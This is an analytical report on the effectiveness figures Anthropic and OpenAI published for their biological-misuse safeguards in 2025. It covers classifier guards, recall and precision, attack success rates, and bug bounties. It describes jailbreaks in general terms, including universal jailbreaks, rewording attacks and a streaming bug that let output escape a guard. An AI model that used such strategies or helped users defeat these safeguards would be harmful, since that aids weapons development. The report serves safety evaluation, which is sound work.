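# Published effectiveness figures for biological-misuse safeguards in the 2025 frontier model launches

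## Why developers published safeguard figures in 2025, and what the terms mean

Biological-misuse safeguards are measures that AI developers take to keep users from getting a model's help with biological weapons. They include training the model to refuse, separate models that screen questions and answers, account bans, and rules about access. Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released the first models that they treated as possibly able to help a novice make a biological weapon. With each launch they published figures on how well the added safeguards worked. These figures include the share of dangerous questions that a filter blocked, the hours that skilled attackers needed to get past it, and comparisons of test scores between people who worked with and without the model.

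The figures result from policies the companies wrote for themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), whose second version dates from April 15 of that year, describe capability levels at which ordinary protections no longer suffice and commit the company to stronger ones. Each company must then satisfy itself that the stronger protections are good enough. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is a redacted copy of the assessment its policy requires. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) summarizes a longer internal report, which went to the group that advises the company on releases. Both companies reasonably withheld details that could help an attacker, but this means that the company selling each model also chose which figures outsiders would see.

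### Two thresholds, applied as a precaution

Anthropic's threshold is called CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses it when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background (an undergraduate science degree, for example) to obtain, produce or deploy such a weapon. Once a model crossed it, the policy required the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Deployment Standard, under which Anthropic had to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the capability. The standard has seven criteria: a model of the threats, several layers of defense, red-teaming (people attack the safeguards before real attackers do), quick repair, monitoring, rules for trusted users, and equivalent protection where partners host the model. Earlier Claude models had run under the baseline standard, ASL-2, which already included training the model to refuse dangerous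 requests.

OpenAI's counterpart is its High capability level in biology and chemistry. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the definition, under which a model is High if it gives "novice" actors (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. The commentary also objects that the definition doesn't specify whether the model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. Anthropic's word "significantly" is similarly vague. The two companies also use different baselines. OpenAI compares the model with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, while Anthropic, in its reading of the ASL-3 standard, counts only harm beyond what attackers could do with the tools of 2023. Any figure for uplift, which is how much better a person performs a harmful task with the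 model than without it, therefore depends on which tools the person is assumed to have without the model.

Neither company had proof that its model had crossed the relevant capability threshold. Anthropic's policy applied the stricter standard unless the company had established that a model was far enough below the threshold. It had established this for the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but not for Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better on some stand-in tasks for weapons work, and some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from anything they had tested before. Anthropic was still evaluating the model at launch and reserved the right to remove the protections if it turned out not to need them. OpenAI's earlier models were already on the edge of its High threshold, and each new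 one added a little capability, so OpenAI judged that these small gains could together put a model over the threshold even if no single result showed when that happened.

The figures therefore describe safeguards against a hazard of unknown size. A safeguard failure is serious if the model can really help a novice, and does little harm otherwise. In the summer of 2025, the two companies could not say with confidence whether their models could provide that help.

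Anthropic made the first of the launches on May 22, 2025, announcing Claude Opus 4 together with its ASL-3 measures (Crouse, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, 2025). A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had thought it might already need the measures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic released the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. In June, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* warned that upcoming models would probably reach High. On July 17, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web, runs code and works through long tasks for the user.

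OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7 as a bundle of models with a router that picks among them. It applied the High level to the slower reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, and extended the added safeguards to a smaller version, gpt-5-thinking-mini, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). This was the first time OpenAI had offered a model at the High level through its API, which lets outside developers build a model into their own products.

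### The attacker that both companies had in mind

Anthropic and OpenAI assumed much the same attacker when testing their safeguards: a novice who wants to make a known weapon and has weeks or months to spend on it. Experts from the biosecurity group SecureBio advised both companies, so their agreement is not fully independent. Anthropic expects such a person to need "substantial and persistent guidance", including dozens of queries, because the work demands knowledge and skill and often goes wrong. OpenAI mapped the steps an attacker would take, marked the critical ones where failure would badly slow or stop the attempt, and likewise concluded that the attacker would have to keep probing the model for weeks or months. OpenAI also considered a second route, in which the model directly helps experts with known threats. It reports that it mitigated this route before launch too, although the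 High threshold concerns novices.

This is why so many of the figures concern universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model to answer what its safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak is a single prompting strategy that works across most or all harmful questions in a domain. A novice may need answers to dozens of questions. If each one requires a new trick, the novice has much more work to do, and each failed try gives the developer another chance to notice the account. A universal jailbreak is therefore far more useful to an attacker than a jailbreak that works on only one question.

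Anthropic adds a condition about quality. Some jailbreaks get the model to answer, but the answers are vague, incomplete or wrong, and may be worthless to someone who cannot spot the errors. Anthropic calls a strategy a "highly effective universal jailbreak" if it works across the domain and also keeps the answers specific and correct. Breadth and answer quality are both matters of degree, so the term has no sharp cutoff.

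Anthropic stated that its ASL-3 measures are not meant to defend against jailbreaks that fail to generalize, or to keep single, commonly available facts from users. One bad answer is therefore weak evidence against the companies' claim, and a test in which nearly all isolated questions are blocked is only indirect evidence for it. This reasoning assumes that novices need extended help. Anthropic concedes that some might instead get a usable plan in one short session, a case it leaves out of its main analysis.

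### The layers around Claude Opus 4

The oldest layer is refusal training, which Claude Opus 4 shares with its predecessors. The main addition is a set of classifier guards, which are separate models that read prompts and answers in real time and block harmful ones. Anthropic calls its version Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic says it first wrote a "constitution" that sorts uses of the model into prohibited ones, ones that could be permissible but touch on the threat model, and clearly permissible ones. It then used this document to generate synthetic prompts and answers of every sort, and fine-tuned language models on them to block the harmful material and let the rest pass. The middle category is probably important, because a classifier trained without examples of legitimate research close to the line could learn to block all biology. At launch the guards covered only biological weapons,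 although the "CBRN" in CBRN-3 stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

Other layers act after the fact. Offline monitoring runs stronger classifiers over past conversations, as far as data retention and privacy rules allow. These classifiers can be slower and more thorough because no user is waiting, but by the time they flag an exchange, the user already has the answer. Monitoring gives Anthropic an estimate of how often the real-time guards fail, and examples for improving them. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report universal jailbreaks, with larger payments for better and more general ones. Threat-intelligence contractors watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks on offer and stolen access keys.

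Anthropic also exempts some customers from the guards. An organization can apply if the classifiers would block its legitimate work, and Anthropic then checks its identity, its security and whether it has followed the usage policy. Anthropic continues to monitor exempted customers and can switch the guards back on.

### The layers around ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

OpenAI began by sorting biological content into three classes, in descending order of risk. The first is weaponization, which covers help that has hardly any legitimate use. The second is high-risk dual-use biology, which covers practical assistance that would serve a vaccine researcher and a weapon maker alike. The third is low-risk dual use, which covers general scientific explanation. OpenAI trained its models to refuse every weaponization request and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics. For GPT-5, it switched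 to a training method it calls safe completions. Ordinary refusal training focuses on whether the model should answer at all, which OpenAI found brittle when the user's intent is unclear. Safe-completion training focuses on whether the answer itself is safe, so the model can respond to an ambiguous question in general terms and leave out actionable details.

OpenAI runs two additional models in sequence to check user messages, the main model's calls to outside tools and its final answers. A fast topical classifier first decides whether content is related to biology. If it is, the content goes to the reasoning monitor, a slower model that determines which class of the taxonomy it belongs to and whether the user may see it. Biology content that the topical classifier misses never reaches the reasoning monitor, so the pair cannot catch it. For GPT-5, OpenAI reused the two models it had built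 for ChatGPT agent.

OpenAI emphasizes account bans more than Anthropic does in making the case for its safeguards. Its automated systems and human reviewers, helped by experts on biological threats, look for users trying to build a weapon, ban them, and watch for their return under new accounts. In extreme cases OpenAI may notify the police. Identifying these users is harder through the API, because OpenAI deals with the developer and often cannot tell which of the developer's customers sent a request. OpenAI therefore added a field in which developers can identify each end user, and it may withhold answers from a flagged user until the monitor has cleared the answers. It can also cut off developers who decline to use the field after repeated harmful requests.

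OpenAI's bug bounty admits researchers by invitation or application and asks them to complete a series of steps with a single jailbreak strategy, so it also targets universal jailbreaks. At both launches, OpenAI was still building its trusted-access program, which would give vetted life-science customers detailed dual-use answers while keeping the weaponization class blocked.

With so many layers, it matters which ones a figure describes. A harmful answer has to get past every layer that checks it, so the layers together cannot miss more attacks than the best single layer does on the same inputs. Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks might together miss 1%, but only if their failures are unrelated. A prompt that gets past the model may also get past the monitor, and in the worst case the two together still miss 10%.

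### Recall, precision and attack success rate

An invented example shows what the commonest figures mean. Suppose that a classifier guard reads 1,000 messages, of which 50 are harmful.

| | Guard blocks | Guard lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages (50) | 40 | 10 |
| Harmless messages (950) | 40 | 910 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the guard catches. If it catches 40 of 50 harmful items, its recall is 80%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. If the guard flags 80 items and 40 of them are harmful, its precision is 50%. A developer can usually raise recall by making the guard block more readily, but this tends to lower precision and leaves more of biologists' ordinary questions unanswered.

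Precision also depends heavily on the mix of messages. If only 5 messages were harmful and the guard behaved as before, it would catch 4 of them and still block 40 harmless ones. Recall would remain at 80%, but precision would fall to 4 in 44, about 9%. A precision figure from a test set full of harmful messages therefore cannot be applied to everyday traffic, where such messages are presumably rare. Recall depends on how hard the harmful messages are to recognize, so a guard that catches nearly every plainly worded request may do much worse on requests that attackers have disguised.

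The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that get a harmful answer, as judged by a stated grading rule. If a red team makes 200 attempts and 6 succeed, the rate is 3%. The grading rule matters as much as the number. It is often a rubric score, which counts how many details from a prepared list an answer contains. If the list has ten details and the pass mark is three, 6 answers may pass. Raising the pass mark to five might leave only 2, which lowers the rate to 1% without any change in the safeguards. To choose a sensible pass mark, testers check how many of the details they get from a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training or other safeguards.

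Even with a fair grading rule, the 3% figure leaves out what matters most in the threat model. The 6 successes could be unrelated tricks that each worked once, or one person's single strategy that worked on six different questions. The second case would be much more alarming, but the rate would be the same. A 3% rate also means about one success in 33 tries, and an attacker with months to spend can make 33 tries unless somebody closes the account first. Some of the tests therefore report hours of effort, or the number of questions that one strategy could answer, alongside or instead of a percentage.

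### What would make a figure a target

None of these measures has a built-in pass mark. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to derive one, adapted from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The developer first sets a risk tolerance, which is the maximum acceptable level of risk, ideally expressed as a probability and a severity. Two kinds of indicator put this tolerance into practice. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable signal of risk, such as a capability score, with a threshold that triggers action. A key control indicator (KCI) is a measurable signal of how well safeguards work, with a threshold they must meet once the paired KRI threshold is crossed. Fixing any two of the risk tolerance, KRI threshold and KCI threshold determines the third. In the paper's fictional example, a developer whose model scores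 60% on a test of hacking skill must reach a certain level of security to keep the yearly risk of economic damage on the order of $500 million below 1%. For safeguards against misuse, the paper suggests a score on a jailbreak benchmark or a monthly count of jailbroken API interactions as possible KCIs. Under the framework, a developer that cannot meet the required KCI threshold must halt development until it can.

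In this vocabulary, CBRN-3 and High serve as KRI thresholds, although both are verbal descriptions rather than scores. The 2025 safeguard figures could serve as KCIs, but they lack thresholds, and Anthropic, for one, decided against setting a numerical target. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that quantifying the link between capabilities and risks remains difficult with current methods.

### Where the figures come from

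The two companies drew their figures from five kinds of evidence, which differ mainly in who attacks the safeguards. In a fixed test, with no live attacker, the developer runs a prepared list of questions, some wrapped in known jailbreaks, and counts how many the safeguards block. Open contests and bounties bring in outsiders who can adapt to the defenses and stand to gain money or reputation, so the results come as hours spent and questions answered. Commissioned testers, including specialist firms and government institutes, work before launch, sometimes with inside knowledge of the safeguards that ordinary attackers would lack. In human trials, people with no training in biology try to answer questions about making a weapon, with or without the guarded model, and the difference in their scores is the closest of the figures to a measure of uplift. Records from use show how often working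 jailbreaks turn up after the model is public, how fast the developer fixes the gap, and which accounts it bans.

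## Automated tests on fixed sets of questions

A fixed-set test requires fewer resources than any other kind of evidence, and it is the only kind a developer can repeat exactly after each change to its safeguards. Because the prompts are fixed, the test doesn't include an attacker who changes tactics after a failed attempt. Many of the percentages that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2025 come from such tests, but the prompts, the grading and the part of the system tested differ so much that few of the figures are comparable.

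### How developers build the tests

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Anthropic's classifier guards, gives the fullest account of such a test. The researchers started from ten questions about chemical weapons and generated thousands of attacks by combining components: jailbreaks from the published literature, new ones from Anthropic's red-teaming, and automatic ways of rewording a text. They then tried each attack on a helpful-only model, which has no safeguards, and kept only the prompts that produced a harmful answer, since the rewording had presumably garbled the question in the others.

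Ten thousand answers are too many for experts to read, so language models grade them. In this test, one model first turned disguised answers back into plain English. Another compared each answer with a rubric that models had compiled from details recurring in helpful-only answers. An attack counted as successful if the answer addressed the original question, was not a refusal, and covered at least 25% of the topics in helpful-only answers, including at least two harmful ones. Anthropic set the threshold at 50% for its later tests on biology.

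OpenAI says biology experts labeled the reasoning monitor's examples by hand and checked their labels against each other. The topical classifier's examples have synthetic labels, meaning that software decided which conversations were about biology. Synthetic labels are probably good enough for identifying whether a conversation is about biology, but they would be a poor way to distinguish between two classes of dual-use research.

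The tests also differ in what they count as blocked. Anthropic's tests of its release-candidate guards (the versions it was preparing to launch) count an item as blocked if the guard stopped either the prompt or the model's answer to it. The attack success rates of Sharma and colleagues are for the whole system, so a refusal by the model itself also counts as a defense. OpenAI's "not_unsafe" score is the share of prompts to which the model gave a safe answer without help from the classifier or the monitor.

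A guard that checks an answer as the model writes it can also act too late. Sharma and colleagues tested for this on 10,000 answers to their attacks. The system blocked 96.7% of the attempts, but in 117 cases the text a user would already have seen was harmful, according to a language-model grader. Counting those cases as blocked overstates the protection by about one percentage point.

### The published figures

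In the table below, WMDP is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, a public set of questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, and VCT is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult virology questions, some with images. The 4.4% rate in the second row comes from Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The paper of the same title gives the rate as under 5%.

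| Source | System tested | Test set | Items | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic; Sharma and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024), refusal training only | Synthetic jailbreaks of ten chemical-weapons questions | 10,000 (blog post) or 5,681 (paper) | 86% of attacks succeed |
| Same | Same model with classifier guards | Same | Same | 4.4% succeed |
| Anthropic | Release-candidate guards, May 2025 | WMDP | Not stated | 64.6% blocked |
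| Same | Same | VCT | Not stated | 72.3% blocked |
| Same | Same | Questions from an internal biology uplift trial | Not stated | 100% blocked |
| Same | Same | 25 biology questions under known jailbreak transformations | 10,000 | 99.7% blocked |
| Same | Same, against an earlier version | Recorded attacks from a bug bounty | Not stated | 98.3%, against 93.1% |
| OpenAI | Topical classifier, ChatGPT agent | Sample resembling live traffic | Not stated | Recall 0.960, precision 0.737 |
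| Same | Reasoning monitor, ChatGPT agent | Hard and borderline biology cases | Not stated | Recall 0.838, precision 0.647 |
| Same | ChatGPT agent, model alone | Red-team prompts; production-like prompts | Not stated | "not_unsafe" 0.879; 0.969 |
| OpenAI | gpt-5-thinking, model alone | Same two sets | Not stated | 0.921; 0.957 |
| Same | gpt-5-thinking-mini, model alone | Same two sets | Not stated | 0.936; 0.968 |

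The two denominators in the first row do not match. The blog post describes a set of 10,000 prompts, while the paper reports the result on 5,681 held-out attacks, which were built from rewordings not used to train the guards. Sampling error would be small with either number, but all of the prompts derive from ten questions, which is a more serious limit.

### From 86% to 4.4%

With refusal training alone, 86% of the synthetic attacks succeeded, and adding the guards cut that rate by a factor of about 20. The researchers had already removed the attacks that do not work, so the 86% is not a typical attacker's success rate.

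Another test in the same paper shows how much the choice of prompts matters. Sharma and colleagues replayed a random tenth of the queries people had sent while attacking an earlier prototype, this time counting an answer as harmful if it had half the detail of a helpful-only model's answer. The helpful-only model itself produced a harmful answer only about 16% of the time. Refusal training lowered this to about 14%, a guard on the prompts to 2%, and guards on both prompts and answers to 0.5%. The researchers think the helpful-only model's rate was so low because attackers had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the safeguards.

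The success rates in the two tests differ by a factor of six or more, but the proportional effects are much closer. In both tests, refusal training stops roughly one attack in seven or eight, and the guards then cut the remainder by a factor of 20 to 30. These proportions seem to be the more reliable finding, and they support the view that the guards contribute much more to the defense against jailbreaks than the model's own refusals do.

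It is less clear how far this result applies to Claude Opus 4, because the tested safeguards covered chemical weapons and the ones Anthropic launched in May covered biological weapons. The result is evidence that the training method works, but it is weaker than evidence from the deployed safeguards would be.

The researchers set the guards' thresholds by trying many combinations and keeping the one that caught the most attacks in the jailbreak set, within fixed limits on false alarms. They had only two thresholds to adjust, so this can't have inflated the result much, but separate sets for tuning and scoring would have made a cleaner test. The held-out attacks were also less demanding than the label suggests. The guard that reads answers did better on them than on familiar attacks. The researchers suspect that the new attacks tended to degrade the model's answers, making them look more suspicious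 to the guard.

The researchers checked whether any single transformation got answers to all ten questions, and none did. In this respect the test is closer to the threat model than most, because it checks directly for universal jailbreaks, though it is small and covers only the attacks the researchers included.

### What the protection costs

A guard that blocks everything would score 100% on every test above, so a robustness figure means little without the corresponding refusal rate.

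With the chemical-weapons guards, refusals on ordinary Claude traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled. Anthropic notes that the rise was not statistically significant. The guards also added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the model, based on API prices and the average length of 1,000 real exchanges, and assuming an efficient implementation.

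The average conceals who pays. Most conversations with Claude have nothing to do with chemistry. On 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, the model refused 3.6% by itself, and the guards blocked a further 3.4%. On exam questions the spread was much wider:

| Chemistry questions | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|
| MMLU, a broad general exam | 1.50% |
| GPQA, a graduate-level exam | 26.05% |

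A working chemist would notice the second figure, and there are signs of the same problem in biology. In an experiment on retraining its safeguards after new attacks, Anthropic recorded false alarms on 17.9% of GPQA's biology questions before retraining and 21.5% after. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers raise fewer false alarms at the same level of robustness, so a developer can restore some of the wrongly blocked answers by using more computing power.

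The 0.38-point figure is also for a safeguard that covers a narrow range of weapons. An earlier prototype, which covered a wider range and was built to resist attacks almost regardless of the side effects, refused about 44% of Claude's traffic. When the researchers applied their improved methods to that wider range, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%.

The refusal rate and computing overhead had both fallen a long way by January 2026. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor in which a linear probe screens every exchange. The probe is a small calculation on numbers that the guarded model already produces, so it adds almost no computation. It passed about 5.5% of traffic on to a full classifier. Over a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, and its computing overhead was 3.5% of the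 previous generation's.

The paper compares the 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, but the two figures are not closely comparable. When the same team ran its own version of the previous generation, the refusal rate on live traffic was 0.073%. Most of the apparent fall in refusals therefore probably comes from stricter calibration of the older design, and the real advance is that the new design needs less computation.

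### Why low coverage of WMDP need not be a failure

Anthropic calls its tests on WMDP, VCT and the internal trial *coverage* evaluations. They contain no jailbreaks and check only whether the safeguards detect a broad range of worrying biology in plainly worded questions. For tests of this kind, letting through 35.4% of WMDP and 27.7% of VCT looks bad.

Anthropic reasonably did not expect to block all of either set. Both benchmarks deliberately leave out the most dangerous material, because publishing such questions could itself help an attacker. WMDP describes itself as a proxy, and VCT excludes some clearly hazardous information. A biology student might ask many of the remaining questions. A guard that blocked them all would be blocking questions largely because of their subject, with little regard to whether the answers would help anyone build a weapon.

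This leaves the correct score for WMDP unknown. It could be 40% or 90%, depending on how many of the questions Anthropic's constitution prohibits, and nobody has published that count. A reader can't tell whether 64.6% is too low, too high or about right. The figure would be more informative if experts had first sorted the questions using the constitution, so that the guards' decisions could be compared with the experts'.

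The internal trial comes closer to the threat model, since its questions are about planning an attack. The guards blocked all of them, but Anthropic does not say how many there were, which makes it hard to judge how much confidence the perfect score deserves. As a rule of thumb, zero misses in *n* independent trials is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 3/*n*, so the guards could still miss 5% of similar questions if the trial had 60, or 20% if it had 15.

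### Ten thousand prompts from 25 questions

The highest robustness figure in the group, 99.7%, comes from a test built on 25 questions that a biology expert wrote to resemble what a real attacker would be expected to ask. Anthropic applied a variety of known jailbreak transformations to these questions to produce 10,000 prompts, leaving out transformations too complicated for even a helpful-only model to answer. The answers came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a weaker model than the one Anthropic was about to release. This may matter if a stronger model can still give useful answers under more complicated transformations.

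A miss rate of 0.3% on 10,000 prompts is about 30 misses, and what they have in common matters more than how many there are. Suppose the set applies 400 transformations to each of 25 questions. If the 30 misses come from 30 different transformations, an attacker gains very little, because each of those transformations works on one question and fails on the other 24. But a single transformation that worked on every question would account for only 25 misses. The test set would then contain a universal jailbreak, and the guards would still score above 99.7%.

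Nothing suggests that this happened, and Anthropic would surely have noticed. But the example shows that an average over prompts is the wrong statistic for the threat Anthropic describes. The best score of any single transformation, which Sharma and colleagues examined for their ten chemistry questions, would be better. Anthropic could have reported it for the biology set in one more line without helping an attacker.

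### Replaying old attacks

For its other robustness test, Anthropic used real attacks from a bug bounty on an early version of the safeguards. It kept the prompts and answers in which the answer had at least half the detail of a helpful-only model's answer. Its previous system, which had withstood thousands of hours of human attack, caught 93.1% of these, and the release candidate caught 98.3%. The miss rate fell from 6.9% to 1.7%, or by about three-quarters.

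Testing a new safeguard on attacks developed against an older one is useful as a regression test, which checks that the new version still stops what the old one stopped. But it overestimates how well the new safeguard will perform against new attackers. The original attackers were probing a different system, and they kept the attacks that exploited its weak spots and abandoned the rest. A new safeguard with different weak spots would score well simply because the attacks weren't designed to exploit them. If its training data also included some of the attacks, or close variants, the score would partly measure memorization.

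Developers also use these sets to guide their work. Sharma and colleagues recommend combining jailbreaks into evaluation sets that are reliable for "hill climbing", or making a change, checking the score and keeping the change if the score rises. This is a sensible way to build a guard, but after many rounds a high score partly reflects how long the developer has tuned the guard to that particular set.

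Cunningham and colleagues avoided the memory problem by testing their 2026 classifiers on about 7,000 recorded exchanges, all from red-teamers whose work had never been used in classifier training. With each classifier set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, the best linear probe let through about 1.4% of attacks. Using the same refusal rate makes the comparison fair, because no classifier can do better just by blocking more of everything. They warn that their counting rule may understate the attacks' success rate, because it counts an attack as blocked even if the flag comes late in the answer.

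Excluding familiar attackers does not account for adaptation, because the remaining exchanges also came from people who were attacking something else. This limitation matters because, according to the same paper, further human testing of the previous generation of guards found two classes of attack that got past them. Replaying older recordings could not have revealed attacks that nobody had yet made.

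### OpenAI's tests of the model on its own

OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent's safety training on two sets of prompts. The first comes from a red-teaming campaign in which people with PhDs relevant to biosafety tried to get weaponization help or actionable dual-use detail. The second is a heavily filtered selection of borderline and high-risk prompts that resemble real traffic. For comparison, o4-mini, an earlier model below the High level, scored 0.779 on the first set and 0.905 on the second.

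ChatGPT agent gave an unsafe answer to 12.1% of the red-team prompts and 3.1% of the production-like ones. OpenAI says its other safeguards are needed for these failures. The prompts are far more hostile than everyday use, so these percentages don't measure how often ordinary users get dangerous answers.

In OpenAI's next launch, gpt-5-thinking did better on the red-team prompts, failing on 7.9%, and slightly worse on the production-like ones, failing on 4.3%. That second change, of 1.2 points, would be well within chance if the set had 500 prompts but hard to attribute to chance if it had 5,000. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini scored higher than gpt-5-thinking on both sets, perhaps because it is less able to produce dangerous detail.

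The red-team comparison also reuses old prompts. Testers wrote them to attack an early version of ChatGPT agent, so GPT-5 had the advantage of facing attacks meant for another model. OpenAI's older o3 had the same advantage but scored only 0.829 on these prompts and 0.899 on the production-like set, so GPT-5's improvement over o3 is probably real.

Because OpenAI reused the topical classifier and the reasoning monitor for GPT-5, it did not retest them, and the system card reprints the July results. This is reasonable up to a point, since the monitor had not changed, but the text it had to screen was different. GPT-5 gives safe completions in place of some outright refusals, so it should produce more text near the boundary between permitted and forbidden biology. The July test set already leaned toward borderline cases, but they came from before GPT-5's launch. Running the new model's answers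 through the old monitor would have shown whether the 0.838 figure still held.

### Why the two recalls do not simply multiply

OpenAI's two guards work in sequence, and it is tempting to combine their figures. The topical classifier catches 96.0% of its targets and passes them on, and the reasoning monitor catches 83.8% of its own:

0.960 × 0.838 ≈ 0.80

Multiplying the two numbers does not give the recall of the pair, mainly because they measure different things. If it did, the pair would miss about one dangerous item in five.

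The topical classifier's recall of 0.960 is the share of all biology content, most of it harmless, that it recognizes in a sample resembling live traffic. Dangerous requests might be easier to recognize as biology than a passing remark about houseplants, or harder if an attacker has disguised them. The figure also partly reflects OpenAI's decision to set the threshold so that recall would be at least 0.95.

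The monitor scored 0.838 on a set that OpenAI deliberately made difficult. The set includes successful jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, along with borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk dual use. The monitor presumably does better on plainly worded requests, but it could do worse on jailbreaks invented after the test.

Multiplying the recalls also assumes that the two guards fail independently, but that assumption matters little for this pair. The system blocks content only if both guards flag it. If both recalls applied to the same set of dangerous items, the pair would catch between 79.8% (if the guards never missed the same item) and 83.8% (if the monitor also missed everything the topical classifier missed). Correlation therefore adds at most four points of uncertainty, while the mismatched test sets could add much more. The system also checks user messages, tool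 calls and final answers separately, which gives it more than one chance to catch an exchange.

Correlation matters far more between the guards and the model's own training, because there an attack has to defeat both. ChatGPT agent gave unsafe answers to 12.1% of the red-team prompts. Suppose the guards miss 20% of dangerous content:

- If the failures are independent, 0.121 × 0.20, or about 2.4% of those prompts, get a harmful answer through to the user.
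- If the answers that the model fails to withhold are exactly the ones the guards fail to recognize, the full 12.1% get through.

Those outcomes differ fivefold, and OpenAI's fixed-set figures don't show which is right. There is some reason to expect the model and the guards to miss some of the same requests, because OpenAI used the same taxonomy of biological threats to train the model and to build the guards. A request the taxonomy doesn't cover could get past both.

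Cunningham and colleagues found similar evidence when they compared how Anthropic's guards scored the same recorded attacks. Two separately trained classifiers, both built from language models, agreed with each other more than a linear probe agreed with the larger of the two.

Pairing the probe with one of the two classifiers brought a large improvement, compared with a modest one from pairing the classifiers with each other, although all three were trained on the same kind of data. Guards that work in similar ways seem to miss many of the same cases, so a developer gains more from adding a second guard of a different design than from adding one of the same design.

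### Precision when dangerous requests are rare

The monitor's precision of 0.647 means that about a third of what it flagged in the test was acceptable. OpenAI said that it had prioritized recall and that the safeguards would sometimes block safe uses. The share of wrong flags will differ in real use because it depends on how common dangerous content is.

If *r* is the recall, *f* the share of harmless items that the guard wrongly flags, and *p* the share of all items that are dangerous, then

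precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The test result does not reveal *f*, because OpenAI does not say what share of its test set was dangerous. If half of the items were, the published recall and precision would imply that the monitor flagged about 46% of the acceptable ones. Those were borderline cases chosen for their difficulty, and the rate on ordinary biology must be far lower, or biologists would find ChatGPT useless. The next table uses an invented rate of 1% and keeps the recall at 0.838. Each row describes 100,000 biology conversations.

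| Share that is dangerous | Dangerous conversations | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 8,380 | 900 | 90% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 838 | 990 | 46% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 84 | 999 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% |

With the same guard throughout, precision falls from 90% to less than 1%.

The realistic row depends on what OpenAI does with a flag. If it blocks an answer, the relevant category is dangerous content, which includes high-risk dual-use biology that legitimate researchers ask about every day. Such content may not be especially rare. But people who are trying to build a weapon, the relevant category for banning an account or calling the police, are presumably very rare. A flag that justifies withholding one answer is therefore very weak evidence that the person who asked is trying to build a weapon. This is a practical reason for OpenAI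 to have human reviewers and biothreat experts check flags before it bans anyone.

The topical classifier's precision of 0.737 is easier to apply to real use, because its test set was built to resemble live traffic. About a quarter of what it passes to the monitor is not about biology. These errors do little harm, because the monitor only checks some extra conversations and the user still gets an answer unless the monitor also flags the conversation.

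## Public challenges and bug bounties

Contests and bounties use live attackers to test the claim that matters most to both Anthropic and OpenAI, that universal jailbreaks are hard to find. Anthropic published fairly full results for its two early contests, which tested safeguards it never deployed, but much less about the safeguards it launched with Claude Opus 4. OpenAI published the results of one contest on GPT-5, but little about its own biology bounties beyond their rules.

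### Anthropic's first bounty

In 2024 Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype of its classifier guards through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. Sharma and colleagues report that 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405, including professors, contractors with experience of attacking language models, and motivated newcomers. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the guards at least three times. Anthropic gave participants two months, ten questions about CBRN weapons and a description of the system's architecture. An answer passed if it earned at least half the rubric score of an average answer from a helpful-only model. The reward rose with the number of questions a report answered, up to $15,000. For most of the program, participants could resubmit a report once after learning which answers had passed.

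No participant got answers to all ten questions with one jailbreak. Of the 113 reports, nine contained answers to more than six questions. When the researchers required as much detail as a helpful-only model's answer, no report had more than five passing answers, and no participant had more than six across all of their reports. Anthropic paid $95,000, almost all of it for partial successes.

Anthropic estimated the headline figure of "over 3,000 hours" by counting the time slots in which each participant used the system and calibrating the total with a survey that paid people $50 to report their hours. The mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so the headline figure is close to the bottom of the range. The researchers warn that self-reported hours may still have made the whole estimate too high.

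One report did seem to answer all ten questions. The researchers did not count it because they traced the result to a bug that let up to 128 tokens (roughly a hundred words) reach the user after the guard had flagged the answer. Excluding it is fair when measuring how well the classifiers work, but a real attacker faces the whole system, including its bugs. In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic recognizes jailbreaks due to infrastructure failures as legitimate vulnerabilities. By that rule, the first bounty arguably produced one report that answered all ten questions.

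The grading erred in the other direction. The best reports mostly earned points without extracting much dangerous detail, and the researchers think many high-scoring answers were substantially less useful than their scores suggest. The questions also varied widely in difficulty, with only four reports getting a passing answer to the hardest and more than 30 to the easiest. An attacker whose project depends mainly on the easier questions would face a weaker defense than the overall result implies.

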